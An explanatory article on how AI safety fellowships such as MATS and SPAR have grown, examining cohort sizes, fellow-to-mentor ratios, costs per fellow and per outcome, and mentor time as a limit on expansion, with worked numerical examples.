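# Cohort Size and the Scaling of AI Safety Fellowship Programs

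## What it means for a fellowship to grow

An AI safety fellowship is a program lasting a few months in which newcomers to AI safety carry out a research project under an experienced researcher. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and it includes both technical and policy work. A fellow usually arrives with a degree or a job in a neighboring field and hopes to leave with a piece of research, a reference and some idea of who is hiring. GovAI, an AI governance research group, runs one such program. Its *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes a fellowship in which people early in their careers and established professionals new to the field spend three months on a governance project.

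The largest in-person fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), based mainly in Berkeley, California, with a second site in London. It had 31 fellows in the summer of 2022 and about 120 in the summer of 2026. SPAR, a remote program, now expects more than 500. People in the field disagree about whether programs like these should keep growing, partly because they use the same words differently. "Size" can mean at least four things and "quality" at least three, and a claim that is true in one sense is often false in another.

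### Who takes part

A cohort is the group of people in one run of a program. Each MATS fellow belongs to a stream, which consists of one mentor, or a small group of mentors, and the fellows they supervise on a shared research agenda. Mentors are working researchers, many at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind or at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and most supervise alongside their regular jobs. Streams vary a lot in size. The largest in the summer of 2026 was the "megastream". MATS's *Summer 2026* explains that the mentors in this stream shared a single application and often supervised projects jointly.

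Research managers are MATS staff who follow a fellow's project between meetings with the mentor. They coach fellows, help with stalled work and keep track of deadlines. The role goes back to the winter of 2022-23, when the program set up a "Scholar Support" team to do similar work, according to MATS's *Winter 2023*.

MATS charges fellows nothing and, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, will give those in the cohort starting in January 2027 a stipend of $1,600 a week, plus travel, housing, office space and weekday meals. Donors cover these costs. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended three early grants totaling $195,000. The cash donations listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency* for 2025 total about $20.9 million, about 96% of which came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation most closely tied to it.

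MATS can add a fellow only if a mentor is willing to take them and there is funding for the place, so a shortage of either can limit a cohort's size. MATS picks mentors first and then looks for fellows who meet each mentor's specifications. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects, and that the number of places depends on funding, which depends partly on funders' interest in that season's mentors. In the Winter 2023-24 cohort, mentors wanted more fellows than MATS could fund, so its executive team rationed places among them.

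### One run, from application to extension

Applications for the Summer 2026 cohort opened on December 16, 2025 and closed on January 18. MATS (2026) estimated that the general form took one to two hours. Applicants who passed that stage then had some combination of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the streams they wanted. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied, 804 reached the stage at which streams review applicants, 189 were ranked by at least one stream, and 126 received offers. For the cohort now forming, MATS makes offers by matching how streams rank applicants with how applicants rank streams, so that nobody gets more than one offer.

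The main program ran full time for twelve weeks from June. Some mentors assign a project, while others talk through ideas with the fellow until something fits. In the megastream, Anthropic held a session at the start where dozens of researchers pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and began work under a primary mentor in the second week. After that, the routine is much the same for all fellows. They can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and messages in between, and most also meet a research manager weekly. They share an office, meals and housing with the rest of the cohort, and go to seminars and workshops.

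Each MATS fellow must write a research plan or project proposal and present a poster at a closing symposium. Fellows can then apply for an extension phase of six to twelve more months of funded research. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of these two milestones. It accepts roughly 80% of applicants, and about three quarters of the cohort continues.

MATS estimates that about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program falls in the extension, which is easy to overlook because every published cohort figure refers to the main program. A simple calculation gives a similar share. If 100 fellows each spend 12 weeks in the main program, that makes 1,200 fellow-weeks. If 75 of them stay for another 26 weeks, the extension adds 1,950 fellow-weeks, or 62% of the total. If all 75 stayed for another full year, the share would be 76%.

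### The cohorts so far

MATS began in late 2021 as a six-week work trial under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), with Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. SERI did not give a headcount, but each participant wrote one article and the organizers expected 10 to 15 articles, so the trial probably had about that many participants. MATS calls the Summer 2022 cohort its first full-scale program.

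| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 (trial) | 10–15, inferred | 1 | 10–15 |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 (or 20) | 2.7 (or 3.2) |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 80–90 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 | – | – | – |
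| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |
| Autumn 2026 | – | – | – |

A dash means there is no reliable count, and several of the other entries have caveats. For Winter 2023-24, Rocket and colleagues give 20 mentors in their opening paragraph but later name 23, seven returning and sixteen new, and don't reconcile the two numbers. The 23 is safer because a reader can count the names. The 20 may leave out people who co-led a stream or ended up with no fellow, but that is a guess.

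The Summer 2024 figures come from a profile of one alumnus, MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, which rounds the number of fellows. MATS planned 80 places for the following winter, and MATS (2025) later reported about 80 to 90 fellows for its last two programs. The Summer 2026 row uses a round number announced in advance, though it fits well with the 126 offers. MATS's *Autumn 2026*, written before that cohort began, gives its planned dates (September 28 to December 4) and its streams but no headcount. The Winter 2026 cohort also lacks a headcount. The figures are therefore weakest for the most recent growth, which people argue about most.

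The rows also add up to more than the number of people MATS has trained. They total about 485 places from Summer 2022 to Summer 2025, while the figure in the announcement opening applications for Summer 2026 was 446 fellows over four years. The most likely explanation is that some people took part twice.

### Four things that "size" can mean

Fellows per cohort is the figure MATS announces and what people usually mean by a fellowship's growth. It affects how many others a fellow could get to know and how large a symposium or shared house has to be. It has risen at almost every step in the table, roughly fourfold since 2022.

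Fellows per year is a better measure than cohort size of what the program supplies to the field, and it depends on how often cohorts run. The Summer 2023 and Winter 2023-24 cohorts had 123 fellows combined, and the next two had between 170 and 180. MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year, so its yearly total can rise even if its cohorts shrink. For example, a program that switched from two cohorts of 120 to three cohorts of 100 would go from 240 fellows a year to 300, an increase of a quarter.

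The fellow-to-mentor ratio (fellows in a cohort divided by mentors) has fallen as cohorts have grown, from 4.4 in Summer 2022 to 1.2 in Summer 2026, because the number of mentors grew faster than the number of fellows. But it rose from 3.4 to 4.0 between Winter 2022-23 and Summer 2023, when MATS had two more fellows and two fewer mentors. Based on headcounts, there was more reason to worry about fellows getting less supervision in 2023, when the cohort was half its present size, than there is now.

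However, the ratio doesn't measure how much time mentors spend with fellows. In the megastream, each project has one primary mentor and may have co-mentors. Some co-mentors are as involved as the primary mentor and others attend meetings only when needed, but each counts as one mentor. Doubling the number of mentors therefore may not double the amount of mentoring. The ratio is also an average across streams with very different numbers of fellows per mentor. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, ran a separate training phase before the Winter 2023-24 program and took ten fellows through to the main program. If he supervised all ten, the other 53 fellows had 22 mentors, or 2.4 fellows per mentor.

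The number of desks and beds a program needs depends on how many fellows are on site at once. Suppose MATS ran three twelve-week cohorts of 120 a year, and three quarters of each cohort stayed on for a six-month extension. (MATS has not said that every cohort will be that large.) On an average day, the main program would have about 83 fellows and the extension about 135. If extensions lasted a year, the extension would have 270. A program can therefore need far more space without enlarging its cohorts if it keeps fellows longer. MATS has been lengthening its extension, which lasted four months for the Winter 2024-25 program.

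Fellows are spread across more than one office, and some work remotely. Five of the 63 fellows in Winter 2023-24 were remote throughout. Of the 36 who went on to the MATS extension that spring, about 16 worked in a London office, four in Berkeley and 16 remotely. Extension fellows now work mostly from the Berkeley and London offices, so the number on site has probably grown faster than the number in the program.

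### Three things that "quality" can mean

Suppose a fellowship has five fellows, and everyone agrees on how to score the value of the research each will go on to do. The scores are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, so the total is 35 and the average is 7. If the program admits a sixth fellow with a score of 4, the total rises to 39 and the average drops to 6.5.

Adding the sixth person makes the average fellow weaker but raises the cohort's total output. An employer hiring from the cohort at random would have reason to mind the lower average, while a funder who wants as much good research as possible should be pleased. The sixth person is the marginal fellow, the one who would miss out if the cohort were one smaller, so the decision to expand is a decision about whether to admit them. A fall in the average does not show that admitting them was a mistake, only that they scored below the previous average,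 as expected in any program that admits its strongest applicants first.

The example assumes that adding a sixth fellow does not reduce what the other five produce. If mentors have less time for each fellow and each of the original five loses one point, those five produce 30, the newcomer adds 4, and the total is 34, less than before the program expanded. The break-even point is a loss of 0.8 per person. A marginal fellow can therefore do good work and still lower the total. A sixth fellow may also help the others with their experiments, and so contribute more than their own score. The size and sign of these effects matter more to the case for growth than the gap between a 4 and a 5.

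Scores that close together may be unrealistic. Rocket and colleagues think the expected impact of fellows is long-tailed, meaning that a few people account for most of it. If the top score in the example is 100 instead of 9, adding the sixth fellow lowers the average from 25.2 to 21.7 but raises the total by about 3%. The chance that the selectors have misjudged someone matters more than this small gain. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that the apparent 4 is really another 100, that adds nearly 5 points in expectation, more than the fellow's apparent score.

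MATS has written, in a passage that Rocket and colleagues repeat, "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". If impact is long-tailed, rejecting a strong applicant is a serious mistake, so this policy makes sense only if admitting a weak fellow does considerable harm to the others. MATS defends it on those grounds, since it regards mentor time as the limiting constraint. The same retrospective describes the applicants who just missed a place as "generally quite talented", but a talented applicant may still not be worth an hour a week of a particular mentor's time. Praise for near-miss applicants is therefore not enough by itself to justify admitting them.

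Most of the figures programs publish about their results are averages or totals. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, which is an average over everyone it has trained. The 9.4 out of 10 that fellows gave a recent program is also an average. The 160 or more papers and 30 or more new organizations and research teams are totals, which would keep rising even if each new cohort were weaker than the last. All four figures could look good whether the last twenty fellows in a cohort of 120 added a great deal or nothing.

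## What each additional fellow costs

A fellowship gets cheaper per person as it grows only if some of its costs do not grow with it. Leadership, an application system and a curriculum are mostly fixed costs, since a program needs them whether it admits 30 fellows or 120. Stipends, housing, travel and compute (computing time for experiments) are per-fellow costs, which the program pays for each person it admits. Step costs stay flat for a while and then jump. If one research manager can follow 12 fellows, the thirteenth requires a second manager, who could then take on eleven more at no extra salary. Office space tends to be a step cost too.

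The average cost of a fellow is then

average cost = F/N + v + S(N)/N

where N is the number of fellows, F the fixed costs, v the per-fellow cost and S(N) the total step costs for a cohort of that size. As an invented example, suppose a program has $1 million in fixed costs, spends $60,000 on each fellow, and needs one $50,000 manager for every 12 fellows or part of 12.

| Fellows | Fixed costs per fellow | Per-fellow cost | Managers | Manager cost per fellow | Average cost |
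|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $33,333 | $60,000 | 3 | $5,000 | $98,333 |
| 60 | $16,667 | $60,000 | 5 | $4,167 | $80,833 |
| 120 | $8,333 | $60,000 | 10 | $4,167 | $72,500 |
| 240 | $4,167 | $60,000 | 20 | $4,167 | $68,333 |

Growing from 30 fellows to 60 lowers the average cost per fellow by $17,500. Doubling again to 120 lowers it by about $8,300, and doubling to 240 lowers it by about $4,200. The average never drops below $64,167, so a program with 120 fellows has already achieved most of the possible savings.

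A funder deciding whether to pay for more places needs to know the marginal cost, which is the cost of admitting one more fellow. In the example, this is $60,000 for most fellows but $110,000 for the 61st, because the program then needs a sixth manager. Over an expansion from 60 to 120 fellows, the marginal cost averages $64,167 per fellow. Someone who budgeted for that expansion using the average cost at 60 fellows would ask for about a quarter too much.

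They could also ask for too little, because fixed costs usually rise when a program doubles. It may need a second site, a finance person and another layer of management. If those add $500,000 a year, the average cost per fellow at 120 fellows is $76,667 instead of $72,500, which wipes out half the saving from doubling.

A program can also spread fixed costs by running more cohorts instead of larger ones. If the $1 million pays for a year of leadership and systems, the program could run three cohorts of 40 instead of one of 120. Each cohort would need four managers, at $50,000 per manager per cohort, and the average cost per fellow would be $73,333, only about $800 more than with one large cohort. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, works roughly this way. Carolina Oliveira, then on its staff, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that it was running 12 bootcamps that year with two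 full-time employees and a pool of contractors. Oliveira thought each bootcamp had probably cost more when ML4Good ran them one at a time, before it had set up its workflows. MATS's move to three cohorts a year could bring similar savings without any cohort getting bigger.

### What MATS pays per fellow

For the Autumn 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and a compute budget of $8,000 a month. Over the ten-week program these come to about $30,000 per fellow, before housing, meals, travel, offices and staff. For Summer 2026, MATS advertised a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute over twelve weeks. The weekly total therefore rose from $2,250 to about $3,000, entirely because the compute budget grew. Fellows might not use their full budgets, but if they do, the increase adds about $7,500 per fellow over ten weeks, nearly as much as the invented program saved per fellow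 by growing from 60 to 120. The stipend is also due to rise in January 2027.

Older figures allow a comparison between average and marginal cost. On Manifund, a website where donors can fund projects directly, MATS estimated that one fellow cost about $35,000, excluding the time of its eight full-time staff. Its latest cohort then had 60 fellows. If each staff member cost $150,000 a year with overheads (an assumption, not a MATS figure) and MATS had 120 fellows a year, staff would have added $10,000 per fellow.

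Donations through Manifund then paid for 8.5 extra places in Winter 2023-24, and MATS later calculated that these had cost $22,400 each. That is well below $35,000, which makes sense if the larger figure included expenses the cohort had anyway, such as office rental and events. MATS quoted $24,400 for an extra place in Summer 2024, and Ryan Kidd (2024), its co-executive director, quoted $35,000 for an extra place in Summer 2025.

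The quoted marginal cost rose by more than half while the cohort grew from 63 fellows to 98. Growth did not necessarily cause the rise. MATS gave no breakdown of these quotes, and it may have changed what it counted as well as what it offered. Trends in cost are hard to interpret in other fields too. *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), from the charity evaluator GiveWell, discusses a cash-transfer program in Nigeria that was about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had expected. Growth had spread the program's central office costs over more people, but the program had also looked for cheaper ways of working, and the Nigerian currency had lost value against the dollar.

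A program can also pay for growth by spending less on each fellow. MATS reduced its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for Winter 2023-24, and Rocket and colleagues write that this allowed it to accept about 18 more fellows. That number seems too high. Over ten weeks of 40 hours, the cut saved $4,000 per fellow, or about $250,000 across 63 fellows. If the $22,400 for an extra place included the stipend, a place at the old rate would have cost $26,400, and the saving would have paid for nine or ten of the 63 places. Even if stipends had been the program's only expense, cutting them by a quarter would have paid for at most 16. The 18 may include people who took part only in Neel Nanda's training phase, though this is a guess.

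MATS had some evidence that the cut would not drive good applicants away. Alumni said they would have taken part for the equivalent of $13.50 an hour on average, with 35% willing to do so for nothing and 85% for $30 or less. However, Rocket and colleagues note that these alumni had already accepted a place and knew how the program had turned out for them. They had also heard of one person whom the lower rate put off applying. They add that the budget isn't really fixed, because a lower cost per fellow might attract more donations, in which case the cut could pay for more places than the savings alone would.

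Staff are MATS's clearest step cost. The program planned to hire three or four more research managers for Summer 2024, when the cohort grew from 63 fellows to about 90. That is one new manager for every seven to nine additional fellows, although some of the hiring was meant to meet fellows' and mentors' existing needs.

Grants give a rough idea of the full cost. Open Philanthropy recommended $3,382,029 for the Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25 programs, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, which reproduces the funder's description. The two cohorts together had 170 to 180 fellows, so the grant comes to a little under $20,000 each. MATS was quoting more than that for one extra place, so other money must have covered part of the cost.

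The next grant was much larger. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists it as $23,648,000 over two years from May 2025, though the site marks the entry as having failed a source check. If MATS ran two cohorts of 100 in each of those years, the grant would come to about $59,000 per fellow. Dividing the $20.9 million that MATS received in donations in 2025 by the roughly 180 places in that year's two cohorts gives about $115,000. But a year's donations can differ from its spending, and MATS may have kept some of the money for later cohorts.

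The extension phase could explain a large part of the gap between these sums and the $30,000 in stipend and compute. If three quarters of fellows stay for another 26 weeks on the Autumn 2026 terms, the extension adds an average of $58,500 for each fellow in the original cohort, almost twice what the main program spends on the same two items. Admitting someone for ten weeks therefore commits MATS to spending more than the ten weeks cost, unless it becomes stricter about who can stay.

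### SPAR's growth at low marginal cost

SPAR has a very different cost structure. It is remote, so it doesn't need to house fellows or fly them anywhere, and part-time, so fellows can keep a job or continue a degree. Projects last three months and take 5 to 20 hours a week (SPAR, 2025). Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024 to bring more people into AI safety, began running SPAR with the Spring 2025 round (SPAR, 2024).

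For Fall 2025, SPAR expected more than 200 fellows and offered over 80 projects, nearly twice as many as in the previous round, and in Spring 2026 it had more than 130 projects. Kairos (2026) expects to accept "well over 500" fellows in the latest round, and says the program has grown fivefold since Kairos adopted a strategy of building programs with a low marginal cost per participant. As recently as January 2026, Kairos had three staff, who also supported more than 100 organizers of university AI safety groups through another program, Pathfinder. A program that had to house its fellows could hardly have grown this fast with so few staff.

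However, each SPAR fellow spends far fewer hours on research than a MATS fellow. At 12.5 hours a week for 13 weeks, 500 SPAR fellows put in about 81,000 hours. The 120 fellows in MATS's summer cohort put in about 58,000 hours, at 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. SPAR therefore has over four times as many fellows but only about 1.4 times as many hours, and fewer hours than MATS if the MATS extension is included. The difference in cost per fellow between the two programs mostly reflects how much research each fellow does.

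Applications have grown faster than places. SPAR received 6,000 this round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos thinks many of the additional applications are weaker, but that the number of strong ones has also risen, though more slowly. The cost model above leaves out this growth because it assumes that costs depend only on how many people a program admits. If it cost $20 to review an application, reviewing 6,000 would cost $120,000, or $240 per fellow in a cohort of 500. That would be trivial compared with what MATS spends per fellow, but it could be one of the larger expenses for a program designed to spend very little per person. Kairos says the influx has forced it to automate much of its screening and operations.

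Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years, and Kairos no longer plans to keep SPAR's variable costs, such as compute, as low as possible. It has hired a new lead for the program and plans to add staff, including research managers to support newer or less experienced mentors. It also plans to follow up more closely with promising fellows. It still wants to grow SPAR and use staff time efficiently.

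Kairos says that one reason for the extra spending is that money is easier to get. It also argues that the spending will achieve more than it would have two years ago. It now estimates that its most promising participants begin doing valuable work within 5 to 9 months, rather than the 1 to 3 years it used to expect. It also assumes that a small share of participants, perhaps the top tenth in SPAR, matter far more than the rest. If so, leaving one of them short of compute or with an inexperienced mentor could lose more than the program saves by being frugal with everyone.

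A second invented example shows why a program might sensibly let its costs rise. Suppose it spends $500 on each of 500 fellows, and ten of them enter the field because of it, at an average cost of $25,000 each. It then spends another $500,000 on managers and compute, and the number rises to 16. The average cost rises to about $47,000, and the additional six cost about $83,000 each. The extra spending is still worthwhile for any funder who values another researcher at more than $83,000. Kairos has not published figures that would show whether SPAR's new spending will do this well.

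How much costs rise will depend mainly on how many fellows each new employee supports. Kairos advertises a base salary of $105,000 to $145,000 for its generalist roles, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. One employee paid $125,000 to cover two rounds of 500 fellows a year costs $125 per fellow. If SPAR instead had one manager for every 12 fellows, it would need 42 managers, at a cost of about $5,250 per fellow. Assigning research managers mainly to newer mentors would add support while keeping the cost much closer to $125 per fellow.

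The $50 million has to cover SPAR as well as university groups, workshops, a residency for generalists, an incubator and a database of candidates. Even if Kairos spent all of it on four SPAR rounds of 500 fellows, that would be $25,000 per fellow, less than MATS's stipend and compute for one autumn fellow.

### Cost per fellow and cost per outcome

The cost per outcome is the cost per fellow divided by the share of fellows who go on to do something useful that they wouldn't have done otherwise, so a low cost per fellow is good value only if that share is high enough. A program that costs $500 per fellow and makes this difference for one in 200 costs $100,000 per outcome, the same as a program that costs $50,000 per fellow and makes it for one in two.

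*2022 AI alignment course impact*, from BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, puts the cost at about £440 per student for 342 students, or about £150,000 in total. Only 18 students were working on AI safety when they were accepted. When BlueDot followed up, another 105 were, which would be about £1,400 for each new person in the field. But a summary of *2022 AI alignment course* attributes only about 20 of those moves to the course, on the view that the other 85 people were already interested and the course sped them up. On that count, the cost is about £7,500 for each new person, 17 times the cost per student. The true figure depends on how much the speeding up was worth and whether BlueDot judged correctly who would have made the move anyway.

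ARENA, an in-person program that teaches technical skills for AI safety over four to five weeks, costs much more per participant. It pays for travel and accommodation but not a stipend, which ARENA cites as a reason its marginal cost is fairly low. According to a commenter, the grant for one round was £245,895, or about £7,500 for each of its 33 participants. Four of them moved straight into AI safety roles, which works out to about £61,000 per person placed, and 24 more were actively looking for such a role. If half of those 24 eventually succeeded, the cost would fall to about £15,000 per person placed. These figures don't account for participants who would have found a role without ARENA, and BlueDot's results were measured after a longer time, so the comparison between the two programs is very rough.

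At ML4Good, size has had little visible effect on the cost of a place. Oliveira put the average cost of a bootcamp for around 20 people at about €30,000, or €1,500 each. The cheapest cost €22,000 for 20 people over eight days. A larger one, planned for 30 people, cost about €40,000. Only 26 came, so it cost slightly more per person than the average. Oliveira explained that bigger groups need a bigger venue and more teaching assistants. Renting space also costs much more in the UK than in Brazil or Colombia. At the average price, leading one participant into a career they would not otherwise have had costs €30,000 if every bootcamp does so once, and €90,000 if only one bootcamp in three does.

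In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 AI safety talent programs and found that only one had published a cost per outcome that included staff and overheads. ML4Good replied that the audit had prompted it to publish an impact assessment that includes this cost, although it has not yet compared its participants with rejected applicants.

Someone who had worked with ML4Good added in the same discussion that the top three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The organizers accept the other 12 partly because they can't reliably predict who the top three will be, and partly because larger groups cost less per person. If the top three do have that much impact, it makes more sense to divide the cost of a bootcamp by three than by 15. At €1,500 a place, that comes to €7,500 for each of the three, and adding places lowers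 that figure only if it brings in more people like them.

Whether expansion lowers the cost per outcome depends on how often the added fellows succeed compared with the existing ones. In the first invented program, 60 fellows cost $4.85 million. If 15 of them enter the field because of the program, it spends about $323,000 per outcome. The next 60 fellows cost $3.85 million, so expansion lowers that figure if at least 12 of them do the same. The added fellows' success rate can therefore be about 20% lower than the original group's before expansion raises the cost per outcome. When the program grows from 120 to 240 fellows, the margin is only about 11%, because the fixed costs are already spread over more fellows.

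The margin is much wider when most costs are fixed. A remote program with $250,000 in fixed costs and $200 in costs per fellow spends an average of $1,450 per fellow on a cohort of 200, but each additional fellow costs $200. It could admit additional people with a seventh of the original group's chance of success and still lower its cost per outcome. SPAR had good financial reasons to admit many more people while it kept variable costs low, and those reasons get weaker as it spends more on each fellow.

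These figures exclude most mentors' time; MATS, for example, does not pay its mentors. Almost all the mentors MATS surveyed in Winter 2023-24 said another fellow would have taken time from their own projects. A place that adds $64,000 to the budget may therefore cost the field considerably more.

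## Mentor time as the limit on growth

One worry about larger cohorts is that each fellow will get less of a mentor's time and learn less, because mentors can spare only so many hours a week. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers. But it was reporting general impressions, mostly about employers' own staff, and it didn't estimate the limit.

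The argument holds only if growth leaves each mentor with more fellows, mentors don't work extra hours to compensate, and fellows do worse with less mentor time. At MATS, the evidence for all three is weaker than one might expect.

### Fellows per mentor

Between Winter 2023-24 and Summer 2026, MATS added 77 mentors and 57 fellows, which lowered the fellow-to-mentor ratio from 2.7 to 1.2. If it had kept the same 23 mentors, a cohort of 120 would have had 5.2 fellows per mentor. MATS would have needed a total of only 44 mentors to keep the ratio at 2.7.

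The later ratio may overstate how much mentoring each fellow gets, because it counts occasional co-mentors as full mentors. Counting streams instead of mentors gives a rough check. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an unsigned analysis of applications for Summer 2026, counts 34 streams in the empirical track, which covers hands-on experiments with AI models. It leaves out Neel Nanda's stream, three streams that dropped out and all the streams in other tracks. If the other tracks had 10 to 20 streams between them (a guess), there were 45 to 55 in total, with 2.2 to 2.7 fellows each.

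That is close to the 2.7 fellows per mentor in Winter 2023-24. Some mentors shared streams then too, so there must have been more than 2.7 fellows per stream. The number of fellows per stream has therefore probably fallen since, but by much less than the fellow-to-mentor ratio. Much of the drop in that ratio seems to come from streams having more mentors.

The ratio also understates how many people a typical fellow shares a mentor with. If one mentor has ten fellows and another has one, the average is 5.5 fellows per mentor, but ten of the eleven fellows share their mentor with nine others, and the average fellow's mentor has 9.2 fellows. In Winter 2023-24, if Nanda supervised ten fellows and the other 22 mentors split the remaining 53 as evenly as possible, the average fellow's mentor had 3.7 fellows, one more than the ratio. A less even split would make the figure higher.

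The median fellow's mentor had two fellows in Summer 2024 and three in Winter 2024-25, according to MATS's account of how it chose mentors for the winter program. Co-mentors count as one mentor, so adding co-mentors can't lower the figure. The winter number was provisional and may be slightly too high, because some co-mentors had not yet decided how to divide their fellows. Still, the two cohorts were about the same size, so fellows can end up sharing a mentor with more people even when a program isn't growing.

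### Hours with a mentor

Contact time is a more direct measure. Rocket and colleagues asked fellows in Winter 2023-24 to estimate how long their mentor spent communicating with them each week. The median was 2.0 hours and the mean was 3.0, so some fellows got much more than the rest. Across 63 fellows, the mean implies 189 hours a week, or about eight hours for each of the 23 mentors. The true figure for mentors is lower if several fellows counted the same group meeting.

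To give 120 fellows the same three hours a week, 100 mentors would each need to spend only 3.6 hours a week. If they gave every fellow one hour, they would each spend 1.2 hours. With 1.2 fellows per mentor, fellows could therefore get as much attention as they did in early 2024, or a third as much.

The stream descriptions MATS published for Summer 2026 suggest that many fellows could expect something in between. One stream on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, offered an hour a week and replies to messages within two days. A cybersecurity stream offered an hour a week and replies within a day. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that develops theories of how neural networks work, promised at least an hour and said two to three hours was not uncommon. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI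 models), offered an hour a week in a group, plus unscheduled meetings.

Actual contact can fall short of these plans. One fellow who worked remotely in Winter 2023-24 said that in the last two or three weeks they met their mentor only once a week, for 20 to 30 minutes, and mostly gave updates.

Group meetings let a mentor take on more fellows without reducing the time each fellow has with the mentor. In Summer 2026, a stream on the mathematical theory of agents planned an hour alone with each fellow and a two-hour group meeting every week. This schedule takes three hours of the mentor's week with one fellow and 12 with ten, but each fellow gets three hours either way. As the group grows, less of that time is about each fellow's own project. Some fellows would notice the difference, and one mentor in Winter 2023-24 switched from group to individual meetings after the research manager passed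 on feedback from fellows.

It is less clear how much fellows lose when they see less of their mentor. In the same cohort, 38% named mentorship as the most valuable part of the program, so a large cut in mentor time would probably hurt many of them. But one fellow whose mentor followed their project only at a high level liked the intellectual freedom, though they would have preferred more involvement. They got enough help from another fellow and their research manager, who can partly stand in for a mentor. These individual comments can't show how an hour more or less of mentoring changes a fellow's research.

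### When sharing a mentor lowers the total

Dividing a mentor's fixed hours among more fellows can lower the average benefit per fellow while raising the total. Suppose a mentor has four hours a week, and the benefit to each fellow is the square root of the hours they get, so each additional hour helps less than the one before. In a second version, the mentor spends the first half hour with each fellow catching up on the project, and only the remaining time is useful.

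| Fellows | Time each | Total benefit without catching up | Total benefit with catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 hours | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 80 minutes | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1 hour | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 40 minutes | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 5.7 | 0 |

The total value of mentoring peaks at four fellows because the mentor has to catch up on each fellow's work. A mentor with eight fellows spends all four hours catching up. Without this, each extra fellow would raise the total, because the first hour with a newcomer is worth more than the time the others lose.

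The case for limiting the number of fellows per mentor depends heavily on how much time a mentor needs before they can help a fellow at all. That time is probably short when fellows work on similar projects, and long when each has a separate project in an area the mentor doesn't know well. If places are expensive, a program should also stop adding fellows well before the total peaks. In the example, the fourth fellow adds only about 0.1 to the total, which would hardly justify tens of thousands of dollars in stipend, housing and compute.

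### Dividing places among mentors

When MATS rationed places in Winter 2023-24, its executive team gave each place to the mentor with whom it thought another fellow would add the most value, up to each mentor's chosen maximum. Rocket and colleagues explain that an experienced mentor might get four fellows before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first fellow might add more value than an experienced mentor's eighth.

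As an invented example, suppose a program has five places to divide between an experienced mentor and a new one. Successive fellows would add 9, 8, 7, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of value under the experienced mentor, and 5 and 2 under the new one. The best split gives four places to the experienced mentor and one to the new mentor, for a total of 35. Giving all five to the experienced mentor would produce 34, even though that mentor is better. The hard part is estimating these values, and MATS relied on its executives' judgment for that.

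Meeting ten fellows separately for three hours each would take a mentor 30 hours a week, nearly a full-time job. A mentor with that many fellows needs to meet them in groups, have them work together or see each of them less. Nanda's fellows worked in pairs during the training phase, and pairs who got into the main program continued their projects, so there may have been only about five projects to follow. Nanda has now worked with about 60 MATS fellows and has far more practice at this than a first-time mentor.

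A mentor with one fellow can get to know the project in detail, but taking on another cuts the time per fellow more than it would in a larger group. If the mentor's total hours don't change, a second fellow halves the time the first one gets, while an eleventh reduces the time each of the other ten gets by only about 9%.

Some managers at AI companies supervise even more people. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that someone at Anthropic had 18. However, these companies can hire people who need little supervision, while many fellows are still working toward that level of independence.

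Most mentors in Winter 2023-24 got fewer fellows than the maximum they had asked for, though some got their maximum and two exceeded it. Only 20% said that another fellow would have reduced the time they spent with their other fellows. So in most streams, a slightly larger cohort would not have reduced the mentoring each fellow got that winter, and money limited growth more than mentor time did. The 20% figure would probably be higher if better funding gave more mentors as many fellows as they wanted.

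### What a fellow costs the mentor

To take on more fellows, 95% of mentors would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% would have taken it from their other fellows. Mentors can therefore spend more time mentoring, at least over the range that MATS asked about, but mostly by doing less of their own research. A survey of fellows wouldn't detect this lost research time, because the fellows could be getting as much attention as before.

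The mentor time each fellow uses may be worth about as much as MATS spends on the place. Rocket and colleagues asked mentors how big a grant would be worth as much to them as their research manager's help. Among those who said the help had saved them time, the answers implied an average value of $690 per hour. At three hours a week for ten weeks, a fellow would use about $20,700 of a mentor's time. MATS calculated that an extra place in that cohort cost $22,400, so including the mentor's time would nearly double the cost. At the median of two hours a week, the time would be worth $13,800. The hourly figure comes from a small group of mentors answering a hypothetical question, so it could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two.

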